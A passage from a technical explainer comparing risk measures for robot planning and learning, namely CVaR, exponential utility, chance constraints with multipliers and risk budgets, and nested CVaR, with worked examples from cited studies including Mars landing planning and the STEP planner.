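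Some of the rules also depend on the story about deposits. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that the fourth and fifth apply to low-level control. If a humanoid robot pays one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target, it cannot perform the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what separate deposits would mean. The third rule is also disputable. A firm that could easily absorb a £10,000 loss but would go bankrupt after losing £1 million might reasonably want more than 100 times as much protection against the larger loss.

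### The reply from expected-utility theory

Economists would instead keep the average and express caution through a curved utility function. As *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) explains, a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supports this approach by showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms of rationality ranks options by the average of some utility function.

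One of those axioms is *independence*. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% brings the same outcome either way. Expected utility satisfies this axiom because the shared 90% adds the same amount to both options.

With CVaR, the robot's preference between the same two routes can depend on when it chooses. At β = 5%, the fast route has a CVaR of 210 and the slow route 50, so the robot prefers the slow one. Now suppose the robot must commit to a route in the morning, when there is only a 10% chance that anyone will need the part, and the cost is zero if nobody does. The fast plan then has a 0.1% chance of costing 1,010 and a 9.9% chance of costing 10, which gives it a CVaR of 30. The slow plan's CVaR is 32, so the robot commits to the fast route. If someone then needs the part, the robot would accept up to 160 in added cost to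 switch to the slow route, even though neither route has changed.

With exponential utility at a = 0.002, the robot prefers the slow route both in the morning and after the call.

A defender of CVaR can reply that the morning choice is reasonable. At that point the fast plan has a 0.1% chance of losing the robot rather than 1%, and someone who worries about the overall chance of disaster may well treat the two differently. Buchak's theory also gives up independence. The reversal does the most harm when a system can revise its plan partway through, because the system may keep undoing its own decisions.

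CVaR and expected utility are closer than the argument suggests. If the threshold s in the CVaR formula is fixed, the formula is an ordinary expected cost in which each minute beyond the threshold is multiplied by 1/β, or 20 at β = 5%. CVaR differs from expected utility only because the threshold changes with the plan. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (Andrieu, De Lara and Seck, 2009) gives a similar reading of a limit on CVaR. It shows that a decision-maker who respects the limit behaves as if unsure which of several utility functions is right and judges each plan by the least favourable one. The calculation also yields a loss-aversion factor.

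Petrik and Ghavamzadeh object to expected utility because it does not explain human behaviour and because people find it hard to state their utilities. The first objection is weak here, since a robot need not copy human inconsistencies. The second matters more in practice, because safety managers can discuss the worst 5% of trips, but few could say whether a should be 0.002 or 0.02.

The choice can also depend on the application. Smith and Chapman recommend CVaR for storm drains, where regulations already refer to rare storms and the loss is a physical volume of overflow. They consider exponential utility better suited to office heating, where the goal is comfort and an extreme failure only closes the building for a day.

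Exponential utility takes much less computation than CVaR. For a simulated system with two stormwater tanks, Smith and Chapman's code took 10 minutes with exponential utility and 136 hours with CVaR, both on 30 processor cores. CVaR takes longer because the controller must also keep track of the cost so far. Wang and Chapman found that exponential utility was the most common risk measure in the literature on autonomous systems, followed by CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) identifies CVaR as the most common in recent research on planning and reinforcement learning.

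### Exponential utility and its breaking point

Part of that popularity comes from *linear-quadratic* control. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus normally distributed (bell-shaped) noise, and the cost is a sum of squared errors and squared effort. Jacobson applied exponential utility to these problems in 1973, and Whittle and colleagues extended the theory in the 1980s and 1990s, including to cases where the controller observes only part of the state. Smith and Chapman list missile guidance, vehicle suspension and satellite orientation control among the applications.

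As a one-step example, suppose a robot is a distance x off its line and steers back by u. A gust then pushes it by w, which has mean zero and variance σ². The cost is u² for the effort plus (x − u + w)² for the remaining error.

A risk-neutral robot minimises u² + (x − u)² + σ². It corrects half the error, so u = x/2, however strong the gusts are. With exponential utility, the part of the score that depends on u becomes

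u² + (x − u)² / (1 − 2aσ²),

and the best correction is u = x / (2 − 2aσ²). The correction is still a fixed multiple of the error, which makes it easy to run on a small computer, but the multiple now depends on the gusts. At aσ² = 0.25, the robot corrects two-thirds of the error.

A game against an opponent produces the same controller. The opponent chooses the gust to raise the robot's cost, but incurs a penalty of w²/(2aσ²), which shrinks as a increases. If the opponent chooses its best gust, the robot faces exactly the expression above. Exponential utility is therefore closely related to *robust control*, which prepares a system for harmful disturbances without assigning them probabilities. For systems that run indefinitely, the risk-sensitive linear-quadratic controller is identical to one from a branch of robust control called H-infinity control.

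Exponential utility works only while aσ² is below 1/2. At 1/2, the expression above divides by zero. The probability of a gust of size w falls as exp(−w²/(2σ²)), but exponential utility weights it by roughly exp(aw²). From there, the weights grow at least as fast as the probabilities shrink, so the score is infinite for every action and the robot has no basis for choosing one. Whittle called this "neurotic breakdown".

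The limit depends on the noise, so a controller that works on a calm day can break down in the wind. If the gusts double in strength, σ² quadruples, and the largest usable a falls to a quarter. Over many steps, the limit also depends on how errors carry forward. The two routes have no such limit, because no trip can cost more than 1,030.

Even without a breakdown, more risk aversion may not have the effect the designer expects. Smith and Chapman designed controllers for a simulated thermostat meant to keep a room between 20 and 21°C, and ran each one 10 million times from each starting temperature. From 19.8 or 20°C, more aversion reduced the variance of the cost and raised its mean, as the usual interpretation suggests. From 20.5°C and above, this trade-off was tiny, and beyond a narrow range of settings more aversion raised both the mean and the variance. Both may have risen because the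 controllers were reducing the most extreme costs, since exponential utility minimises neither the mean nor the variance. In a linear-quadratic version of the thermostat, the expected trade-off held over a wide range.

### The single worst simulated future

Many robots estimate risk by simulating possible futures before each move. They can judge a move by the worst of these futures, by the average, or by CVaR. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) argues for CVaR in robots that move among other moving objects. It addresses the case where a robot enters a clear gap just before an obstacle closes it.

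For each possible command, consisting of a speed and a turn, their planner simulates futures in which the obstacles stand still, keep going, give way or behave aggressively. It scores the command by its average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of the danger, which depends on how close the robot comes to a collision. A separate safety filter then checks the chosen command against nearby obstacles and can replace it.

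Han and Zhu object to using the worst future as the measure because one freak simulation can determine the result. The robot may brake, hesitate or take a long detour even though nearly all the futures are safe. The average has the opposite fault, because a rare collision may barely change it when most futures are harmless.

Using the worst simulated future also makes the measure of risk depend on the number of simulations. If 1% of futures contain a collision, a set of 20 simulations includes one about 18% of the time, and a set of 500 almost always does. A robot with a faster computer could run more simulations and would therefore behave more cautiously in the same situation. CVaR does not have this problem, but it is hard to estimate when β is small. Under Han and Zhu's error bound, halving β quadruples the number of simulations needed for the same accuracy.

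Their experiments, all in simulation, give little evidence about which measure to choose. None of them tests the worst-future score. The closest comparison replaces CVaR with the average danger and keeps the same filter. The robot with CVaR reached its goal in all 60 runs through bottlenecks, and the robot with the average reached it in 59. Removing the filter mattered far more, as success with CVaR alone fell to 18%. In another simulator, the best standard controller succeeded in 53% of runs on its own, while a standard controller with the filter but no CVaR planning succeeded in 97%.

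On DynaBARN, a public benchmark for navigation among moving obstacles, the established planners DWA and TEB succeeded in 97% and 93% of runs, compared with 80% for the full CVaR planner. There is a good argument for CVaR here, but in these tests the safety filter and the quality of the underlying planner affected the results more than the risk measure did.

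## Choose between a penalty for failure and a limit on its probability

A system with a failure penalty will take on more danger whenever it gains enough time in return. Many owners would rather state a limit, such as losing the robot on at most one trip in 200. The two forms are:

- penalty: minimise E[C] + L × P(failure)
- limit: minimise E[C] subject to P(failure) ≤ Δ

C is the cost excluding the failure penalty L, and Δ is the highest failure probability the owner will tolerate. The condition in the second form is a *chance constraint*. Engineers often state it as a confidence level. In *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy* (Oguri, 2024), for example, 99% confidence in staying safe means a Δ of 1%.

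On the building site, a Δ of 0.5% rules out the fast route, which loses the robot on 1% of trips. Any penalty above about 2,222 minutes also makes the robot take the slow route. But if the slow route took three days, a robot with a penalty of 3,000 minutes would take the fast route, while a robot with the limit would still take the slow one.

*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that the people responsible for most space missions want an explicit limit on the probability of failure. Before the Spirit and Opportunity rovers entered the Martian atmosphere, for instance, ground operators checked that the chance of a safe landing was above 91% and 96% respectively. Satellite operators similarly use a threshold on collision probability to decide when to move a satellite.

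A designer can use a penalty to enforce a limit on the probability of failure by calculating the failure probability that each penalty produces and adjusting the penalty until the result meets the limit. Many methods for enforcing a limit work this way. According to a summary in NASA Tech Briefs (2013), a penalty cannot explicitly bound the probability of failure, but this is true only of a penalty fixed in advance.

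### How a penalty can enforce a limit

These methods score each plan by E[C] + λ × (P(failure) − Δ), where the *multiplier* λ is the penalty per unit of failure probability. For a given λ, the term λ × Δ is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The best plan is therefore the same as it would be under a failure penalty of λ, and the remaining task is to find the right λ.

Ono and colleagues search for it as follows.

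1. Plan with λ at zero. If that plan meets the limit, use it.
2. Otherwise, find the plan with the lowest failure probability of all. If even that plan breaks the limit, report that the problem is infeasible.
3. Take two values of λ, one too low to meet the limit and one high enough.
4. Plan again with a value in between, calculate the failure probability, and replace the lower value if the plan breaks the limit or the upper value if it doesn't.
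5. Repeat until the error is small enough, then use the plan for the upper value, which meets the limit.

The search typically takes 10 to 30 rounds. A reinforcement learner adjusts λ more gradually, because it has to estimate the failure probability from experience. After each batch of runs, it changes λ to

max(0, λ + η × (P(failure) − Δ)),

where η is a small step size. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual routine, which alternates between improving the policy and updating λ.

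Researchers call the underlying problem a *constrained Markov decision process*. The system has its usual reward and a second running total, whose average must stay below a limit. If the designer counts 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other, that average is the probability of failure. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) trains its comparison controllers this way, requiring them to reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95.

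### Two paths and a coin

Sometimes no value of λ gives the best result. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two paths and a 1% limit on the probability of failure. Path A costs 20 and fails 0.5% of the time. Path B costs 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. B breaks the limit, so a planner that must choose a single path chooses A. But a planner that chooses each path with probability 1/2 has an expected cost of 15 and a failure probability of exactly 1%.

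With a failure penalty L, the scores are:

- path A: 20 + 0.005 × L
- path B: 10 + 0.015 × L
- coin toss: 15 + 0.01 × L

All three scores equal 25 when L is 1,000. Below 1,000, B has the lowest score, and above 1,000, A does. The coin toss never has the lowest score on its own, so no fixed penalty makes it the only best choice. A learner that adjusts λ may keep switching between the two paths. When λ is under 1,000, it learns B, whose failures raise λ, and when λ is over 1,000, it learns A, whose low failure rate lowers λ. Over a long training run, this averages out to the coin toss, but the finished policy may be whichever path the learner was on when training stopped.

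Ono and colleagues prove that a problem with one limit never needs a mixture of more than two plans. In their simulations with randomly placed obstacles, mixing improved the objective value on only 37 of 200 maps, and often only slightly. The largest improvement they report came from a path-planning problem with a 2% limit. The safe path was 130.8 long with a 0.64% risk, and the short one was 98.7 long with a 2.28% risk. Taking the short path 83% of the time brought the average length down to 104.2. A planner might reconsider the 2% limit in this case, since a limit of 2.3% would allow the short path every time.

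Choosing a mission's risk by coin toss is fairly harmless for a fleet. Ono and colleagues imagine 1,000 landers of which 999 must land safely. The best mixture in their Mars example then sends 849 to one site and 151 to another, which can be done without a coin. With a single lander, they concede that whether to toss a coin depends on the point of view. Anyone who has seen the toss come up for the riskier site knows that the lander's probability of failure is now above the limit.

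A stronger objection is that if the owner can say what a failure costs, the coin toss is never better than both of the plans it mixes. At a loss of 2,000, A scores 30, the coin toss 35 and B 40. At a loss of 500, B is best and the coin toss is again in the middle. The coin toss helps only because the limit allows a 1% chance of failure but forbids 1.5%. For one expensive vehicle, it seems better to choose A or reconsider the limit.

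### Divide the risk budget

A limit on the probability of failure can apply to each step or to the whole mission. If each of 100 steps has a 0.1% limit and failures are independent, the mission could fail 9.5% of the time. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, argue that a mission-wide limit is often more meaningful, but it is harder to plan with because the risks at different steps depend on one another. For example, a robot that has drifted toward a wall is more likely to hit it at the next step. Wang and Gros show that an exact step-by-step solution exists, but the planner's state must include a whole function, which makes the computation much harder.

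A simpler method divides the limit among the mission's steps. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the steps' separate chances, so if each step stays within its allowance and the allowances add up to 1%, the mission meets a 1% limit. The total is the mission's *risk budget*.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates how to divide the allowed probability of failure across a route, using a racing car that may hit a wall in at most 0.1% of races. Instead of keeping the same safety margin everywhere, a good driver would cut close to the wall at the corner, where a thin margin shortens the path, and stay well clear of it on the straight, where a thin margin wouldn't.

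Suppose a robot has to drive along a wall in the open and then along another wall in a narrow passage. Its sideways position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and for simplicity, it can collide at only one moment in each stretch. The probability of a collision over the whole drive must not exceed 1%.

| Allowance in the open | Allowance in the passage | Margin in the open | Margin in the passage |
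|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 25.8 cm | 25.8 cm |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 30.9 cm | 23.7 cm |

If the passage has room for a margin of only 24 cm, an equal split of the allowance rules it out and the robot has to make a detour. Moving 0.4 percentage points of the allowance to the passage makes it usable, but requires another 5 cm of clearance in the open, where there is plenty of room. When the objective changes smoothly, a planner can keep moving allowance until a little more of it would improve the objective by the same amount everywhere. That common improvement per unit of probability is the multiplier again.

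The sum overstates the risk, but usually not by much. If failures are independent, a plan that uses all of a 1% budget has a true risk of just over 0.99%. The overstatement is greatest when failures always happen together. If ten steps with equal allowances either all fail or all succeed, the true risk is a tenth of the budget. In a path-planning test by Ono, Pavone and colleagues, plans made under limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of 10,000 simulated runs.

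### Mars landings under a risk limit

The same study planned landings on a real stretch of Martian terrain, using orbital images to mark rocks and steep slopes as failures. The map was 2 km square and divided into one-metre cells. The simulated lander could correct its course three times, by up to 3,000 m during entry, 20 m during powered descent and 6 m during final hazard avoidance. Each correction had a random error. The cost was the distance that a rover would then have to drive to visit its science targets. (An earlier study, Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, treated the landing and the drive as four stages of one decision.)

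| Limit | Aim point | Expected drive | Failure probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Near target D | 637.81 m | 0.990% | 725.2 m |
| 0.1% | Near target E | 645.49 m | 0.016% | 801.0 m |
| 0.01% | Near target E | 645.54 m | 0.0094% | 910.5 m |

(The 2014 paper prints 644.82 m for the middle plan. The 2016 paper gives 645.49 m for the plan with that risk, which fits the multipliers, and 644.82 m is the average drive for its coin toss.)

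Under the 0.1% limit, the chosen plan uses only about a sixth of the allowed risk. When the multiplier passes 801, the best aim point jumps from D to E and the risk drops from 0.574% to 0.016%, so no multiplier selects a plan with a risk between those values. Choosing randomly between the two plans, with the odds weighted to use the whole allowance, would shorten the average drive by only 67 cm.

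The 1% limit also implies a low penalty for failure. Its multiplier is 725 m, so losing the whole mission counts for barely more than the one drive that the rover is about to make. Less than 8 m of extra driving would cut the risk of failure by a factor of about 60, but the plan doesn't include it because there is no credit for going below 1%. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore also check whether the multiplier is a believable penalty for a failure.

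A planner can also choose a landing site without limiting the probability of failure. In *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information*, Patel, Al-Husseini and colleagues (2026) simulate a lander that cannot see small hazards until it is low. They score sites with exponential utility or an approximate CVaR. This improved the worst 1% of outcomes compared with scoring by the average, most of all when terrain details became visible late. Such scores favour safer sites, but a mission manager cannot use them to read off the probability that the landing will fail.

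### A rover that learns its own penalty

Unlike the landing planner, a learner starts without a map or known error sizes, and it has to adjust the penalty while it is still finding out how dangerous its policy is. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tests this on a small grid with a rover, a goal and rocks. Shorter paths have more rocks along them. The rover moves at random 5% of the time. It loses 0.01 reward per step and λ for hitting a rock, which also ends the run. The rock penalty λ starts at 0.6, equal to the penalty for 60 steps.

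With a limit of 1%, each crash raises the penalty λ by 0.99 × η and each safe run lowers it by 0.01 × η. The changes balance when the rover crashes once in 100 runs. If it crashes more often, the penalty rises and the rover learns a wider path.

The researchers tried limits of 1% and 50%, and the rover took a safer path under the stricter limit. Their method, which trains the policy on a running forecast of future reward minus penalties, learned faster and less erratically than a standard multiplier method that waits for whole runs to finish. Each test used 1,024 runs, which is rather few for a 1% limit, since a policy whose true crash rate is 1.5% would pass about one time in ten.

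A second experiment shows that the same fixed penalty can be too weak for one robot and too strong for another. Six simulated robots had to move forward while keeping their average motor torque below 25% of the maximum. With a fixed penalty of 0.1, the swimming robot still averaged 32.8%. The same penalty lowered the torque of a running robot, HalfCheetah, to 13.9%, but its reward fell to −0.4, compared with 2,989.5 without a penalty, because it had practically stopped running. With an adjustable penalty, HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547.1 at a torque of 26.7%, slightly over the limit.

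That is still above the limit, and two of the other five robots also exceeded it, at 25.2% and 26%. Tessler and colleagues prove that their method ends up within the limit, but the proof assumes that every policy where the search for lower torque could get stuck already meets the limit. In practice, a learner may still exceed a limit enforced through a multiplier.

Training with a multiplier can miss the intended limit by a lot. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a multiplier and a budget of 1% to train controllers that choose how long to wait between updates. The best versions still broke hard safety limits at rates of 7.95% for a simulated pendulum and 35.40% for a simulated quadrotor, and the final versions were worse. An alternative that overrides unsafe actions at run time had no such violations by construction.

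### Limits on the worst cases

A limit on an average, like an objective based on one, can miss rare disasters. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit on CVaR instead. Its algorithm alternates between retraining the policy and adjusting both a multiplier and the threshold s from the CVaR formula. It applies CVaR to individual time steps, so the tail contains the worst moments rather than the worst trips.

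They tested it on four simulated navigation tasks, with random noise added to every action. The table compares its results with those of the same learning algorithm without a limit, averaged over the last ten test runs.

| Task | Violations, no limit | Violations, CVaR limit | Reward, no limit | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
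| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The caution greatly reduced the reward in three of the tasks, and in Button it eliminated nearly all of it. Ten runs without a violation are also weak evidence of safety, since a policy that breaks the rules in one run out of ten would get that result about a third of the time.

The table does not show that CVaR was responsible either, because the comparison learner had no limit at all. In these tasks a step either breaks a rule or doesn't. If a fraction p of steps break a rule, and p is below β, the CVaR is p/β, so a CVaR limit of 0.1 at β = 10% amounts to a 1% limit on the share of bad steps. A CVaR limit differs from a limit on probability only when violations vary in size, as when a robot can exceed a safe speed by a little or a lot. Lee and colleagues also ran tasks of that kind, and the learned threshold correctly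 settled at the start of the worst fraction β of the robot's speeds. The method needs long training, 5 to 18 million steps in these experiments, and careful tuning of the step sizes.

### What a limit leaves out

A chance constraint treats a scratched bumper and a destroyed robot as equal failures if both meet its definition of failure. On the building site, the slow route satisfies a 0.5% limit on the probability of failure whether a loss is counted as 1,000 minutes or 10,000. The larger figure raises the route's CVaR at 5% from 50 minutes to 230, so a CVaR limit of 100 minutes would rule the route out only in that case. Designers can also set separate limits for minor and serious failures.

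A designer can reward a planner for reducing risk below the limit by keeping a realistic failure penalty in the objective and adding the limit as a constraint. With a penalty of 2,000 and a limit of 1%, the planner in the two-path example chooses A without flipping a coin. In the Mars example, a mission that valued its lander at much more than 801 m of driving would aim for E even under the 1% limit.

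A robot that never sets off still satisfies a limit on crashes. In their path-planning tests, Ono and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for missing the goal and only 0.00001 per unit of distance, because a larger distance penalty could have made staying at the start the best plan.

Finally, the limit may be impossible to meet. A limit of zero cannot be met whenever the disturbances have no maximum size, as with normally distributed errors. A reasonable limit can also become impossible to meet after the mission starts. If rain triples the danger on the building site, the slow route's risk rises to 0.3%, and a robot with a 0.2% limit has no permitted route. A planner with a penalty would still rank the two routes, but a planner with only a limit returns no plan.

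The designer therefore has to specify a fallback in advance. A rover on flat ground can stop and wait for instructions, if the risk of staying there is also acceptable. A descending lander can't stop, so the sensible fallback is the plan with the lowest failure probability, which the second step of the search for λ has already computed.

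## Build the risk measure into planning and learning

A planner that minimises expected trip time can ignore the time already spent. If the robot has lost 100 minutes in a queue, the total for every remaining option rises by 100 minutes and the ranking stays the same. The ranking also stays the same under exponential utility, but it can change under CVaR, because whether a trip is among the worst 5% depends on its total time, including the time already spent.

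### A plan that looks wrong halfway

Suppose the robot on the building site first has to pass a gate, where it loses 100 minutes on one trip in ten. After the gate it can take the main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a shortcut, which takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise. The owner wants the lowest CVaR at 5% for the whole trip.

Trips without a delay take at most 60 minutes, so the worst 5% of trips are the worst half of the delayed ones. That half averages 120 minutes with the shortcut and 130 with the main road, so the best plan is to take the shortcut after a delay. Without a delay, the choice has no effect on the CVaR, and the shortcut is faster on average.

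Suppose the robot reconsiders its route after passing the gate. The shortcut takes 60 minutes in the worst 5% of cases, and the main road takes 30. A robot that applies the 5% measure to the rest of the trip therefore switches to the main road, whether or not it was delayed. This raises the CVaR of the whole trip from 120 to 130 minutes and the average trip time from 25 to 40 minutes.

A way of ranking plans is *time-consistent* if it never causes such a reversal, but CVaR over whole trips is not. To handle this, a designer can have the robot remember the cost so far, or apply CVaR anew at each step and plan with that stepwise measure from the start.

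### Remember the cost so far

Once the threshold s in the CVaR formula is fixed, the robot only has to minimise its average excess over s. In the gate example, the best threshold is 110 minutes, so the robot starts with an allowance of 110 minutes and subtracts each minute it uses.

After a delay, the robot has 10 minutes left. The shortcut then runs over by 50 minutes one time in ten, an average of 5 minutes, while the main road always runs over by 20. The robot therefore takes the shortcut, as originally planned. With 40 minutes left, it would take the main road, which is certain to fit within that time. A policy based only on the robot's location could not make both choices.

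*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) credits this method to Bäuerle and Ott, who published it in 2011. The planner finds the best action for each combination of location and allowance, then picks the starting allowance that gives the best CVaR.

The extra memory makes the problem much larger. Muni and colleagues use 5,000 levels of allowance in their main experiments, so the planner must solve 5,000 versions of every location. Their bound on the rounding error is proportional to the gap between levels divided by β, so halving β requires twice as many levels to guarantee the same accuracy.

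A method from 2015 seemed to remove the need to track past costs by splitting the CVaR of a whole mission into CVaRs at changing levels of β. Researchers built several algorithms on it. Muni and colleagues describe work from 2023 and 2025 showing that the method optimises the wrong objective and can miss the best policy.

### Apply the measure afresh at every step

The alternative is a *nested* risk measure. The planner starts at the last decision, calculates the CVaR of the remaining loss, and treats the result as a guaranteed loss when it evaluates the decision before. It repeats this step back to the first decision.

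After the gate, the shortcut scores 60 and the main road 30, so the robot plans to take the main road. At the gate, the total is then 30 or 130, and its CVaR at 5% is 130. The robot will never have a reason to change this plan, and it doesn't need to remember past costs. But the owner cared about the CVaR for the whole trip, and this plan has the worse one.

Nesting also makes a 5% measure far more pessimistic than one based on the worst 5% of all cases. Over two steps, the score depends on the worst 5% of second-step outcomes within the worst 5% of first-step outcomes, or roughly the worst 1 in 400 cases. Over three steps, it depends on about the worst 1 in 8,000.

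The gap grows with the path's length. For example, a path might have 100 steps with independent, normally distributed costs, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The CVaR of the whole path at 5% is about 121, because high and low costs largely cancel out. The nested score is about 306, because it adds 2.06 standard deviations at every step. To get a nested score of 121, the designer would have to set β at about 89% per step.

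This calculation assumes that the costs of the steps are independent. If the robot has misjudged its position, for example, all 100 steps may go wrong together. If the costs always rise and fall together, the CVaR of the whole path is also 306, and nesting doesn't exaggerate the risk. Real terrain is somewhere between these two cases, so a nested β doesn't correspond to a fixed share of trips that a designer could explain to an owner. Muni and colleagues also describe nested policies as harder to interpret and often too conservative.

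### STEP, a planner for rough ground

Nesting is nonetheless practical enough to run on real robots. *STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a planner that uses nesting to guide robots through caves and over rubble. A longer paper, also called *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023), describes the version that ran on wheeled Husky and four-legged Spot robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research competition in underground environments.

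STEP repeats these stages as the robot moves:

1. **Terrain map.** The software combines recent laser scans, separates ground from walls and ceilings, and estimates the height of each cell in a grid. It also estimates the uncertainty, which is larger where there are few measurements.
2. **Risk map.** Each cell gets scores for hazards such as collisions, steep slopes, steps, drops and mud. Every score has a mean and a variance. STEP combines them into one normal distribution and calculates its CVaR.
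3. **Long-range path.** A search over the grid minimises the sum of the cells' CVaRs plus a charge for distance. It excludes cells above a maximum risk.
4. **Short-range control.** The controller compares candidate movements, including braking and the previous plan, and refines the best one within limits on speed, tilt and distance from obstacles. If every candidate would collide, the robot brakes as hard as it can.
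5. **Recovery.** If the robot tilts too far, it backs up slowly along the path it came by. If its wheels are stuck, it wiggles in a figure of eight. If it is trapped in a forbidden area, it picks a nearby safe spot and raises the permitted risk until it finds a way out.

(The papers' formula for the speed limit, as printed, allows higher speeds where the risk is higher. The explanation beside it says the opposite, so the formula is presumably a slip.)

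In the second stage, poor visibility raises the risk score of a patch of ground. Suppose the robot has seen one patch well and estimates its risk at 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A more distant patch looks smoother, so its estimated risk is 0.20, but the standard deviation is 0.10. At β = 95%, where the score is close to the average, the patches score 0.30 and 0.21, and the robot chooses the distant one. At β = 5%, they score 0.34 and 0.41, and it chooses the one it has seen well. If a closer look then halves the uncertainty about the smoother patch, that patch's score falls to 0.30 and the robot chooses it again.

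The size of the grid cells also affects caution because the distance penalty uses the squared length of each move. Halving the cell width doubles the number of risk scores along a path and halves the total distance penalty. With the other settings unchanged, risk then counts four times as much relative to distance.

Fan and colleagues tested different risk levels on 50 random simulated maps, with a goal 8 m away. (The papers number the levels in the opposite direction, so their 0.95 is β = 5% here.) At β = 95% the robot usually took shorter paths, while at β = 5% it made long detours with a lower maximum risk along the way. This confirms that lowering β makes the robot more cautious, but the study did not measure travel time or count failures at each level, so it does not show how many accidents the longer paths prevent. The simulation also assumed that the robot always knew its position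 and followed its path exactly.

The field runs show that the planner works outside a simulator, but they do not compare risk levels either. Spot covered 420 m of a lava tube in 24 minutes, an average of about 0.3 m/s. Husky explored two levels of an abandoned subway station. In maps from the station, extra caution enlarges obstacles, gives unseen areas a higher penalty and closes narrow openings. An earlier planner without the uncertainty estimates kept changing its route as noise made obstacles appear and disappear. Dixit and colleagues report that the planner found safe paths through six difficult sections in the competition, including a warehouse laid out as if after an earthquake and a cave opening that a person would have to crawl through.

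Other work provides some evidence that the choice of risk measure affects failures. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) tested a vehicle that had to choose where and at what angle to drive over a row of obstacles. The vehicle did worse when its planner used the mean instead of CVaR.

STEP's assumption that risk is normally distributed is a weak point. In *Learning Risk-aware Costmaps for Traversability in Challenging Environments*, Fan, Dey and colleagues (2021) checked STEP's risk model on data from six underground sites and found that its thresholds missed the true ones at most risk levels. They trained a neural network to predict the thresholds and CVaRs directly from laser scans. The network was more accurate and took 49 milliseconds per map instead of 242, but it performed less well in a limestone cave left out of the training data. It learned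 from STEP's own average risk scores rather than from actual falls, so it can correct the spread of those scores but not consistent errors in how STEP scores a hazard.

### Learn from the worst runs

A standard reinforcement learner starts without a risk map. For each action in each state, it estimates a single number, the average future reward. *Distributional reinforcement learning* instead estimates the whole distribution of future reward, for instance by estimating its 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles, and so on.

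To learn the 5% level, the learner lowers its estimate when a result falls below it and raises it by a nineteenth as much when a result lands above it. The estimate settles where one result in 20 falls below it. Averaging an action's lowest levels gives an estimate of its CVaR.

A robot that then takes the action with the best CVaR in every state makes the same mistake as the robot that reconsidered halfway, because it ignores the time already spent. In the gate example, it would compare 60 minutes with 30 for the routes after the gate and take the main road. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that methods that choose actions this way learn a policy that is optimal for neither whole-mission CVaR nor nested CVaR.

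*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, without the estimates, making actions more likely if they led to good runs. For CVaR, the learner learns only from the worst fraction β of each batch of runs. At β = 5%, it uses 50 of every 1,000 runs, and at β = 1% it uses 10. Other things being equal, an average over 50 runs is about 4.5 times as noisy as an average over all 1,000.

Throwing away the other 950 runs also causes what researchers call "blindness to success". If the robot finds a safe way through in one run, that run will not be among the worst 5%, so the learner discards it.

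One remedy is to keep the average as the objective and limit CVaR, using a multiplier to enforce the limit as in the last section. All 1,000 runs then help improve the average, and the worst 50 determine the penalty. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) used this method to teach a four-legged robot to walk. At β = 25%, the method learned more slowly at first than a standard risk-neutral learner but reached a comparable average reward. Two methods that maximised CVaR directly learned less from their successes.

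Their limit is a training device rather than a safety requirement. It is based on the policy's recent results and rises as the worst runs improve, so that the penalty continues to push the policy to do better on those runs. It does not guarantee any particular level of performance.

Muni and colleagues instead improve the method that tracks the cost so far. In the original version, the learner gets no feedback until the end of a mission, when the total overspend becomes known. The problem is worse in missions with no fixed end, where if the calculation starts with every action valued at zero, those values never change and all actions appear equally good.

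The 2026 version penalizes time overruns as they happen. Suppose the robot has 10 minutes left and the main road consists of three 10-minute stretches. The penalties are 0, 10 and 10 minutes, which add up to the same 20 minutes as before, but the learner now receives each penalty with the stretch that caused it.

The method also learns more from each run. When the robot makes a move, the learner can work out what the move would have meant under any other allowance, so it updates all of them at once. It can still learn from a run that stays within a generous allowance but exceeds a strict one.

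Muni and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that is penalized 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and that sometimes slips in the wrong direction. A single training run produced policies for every β from 1% to 100%. The robot entered fewer craters as β fell, and at a β of about 50% to 60% it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. The learner closely matched a planner that knew all the probabilities, except around that switch, where its results varied more. So far Muni and colleagues have shown the method working only on problems small enough to store in a table. They expect it to extend to neural networks but have not tried it.

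### Policies with adjustable caution

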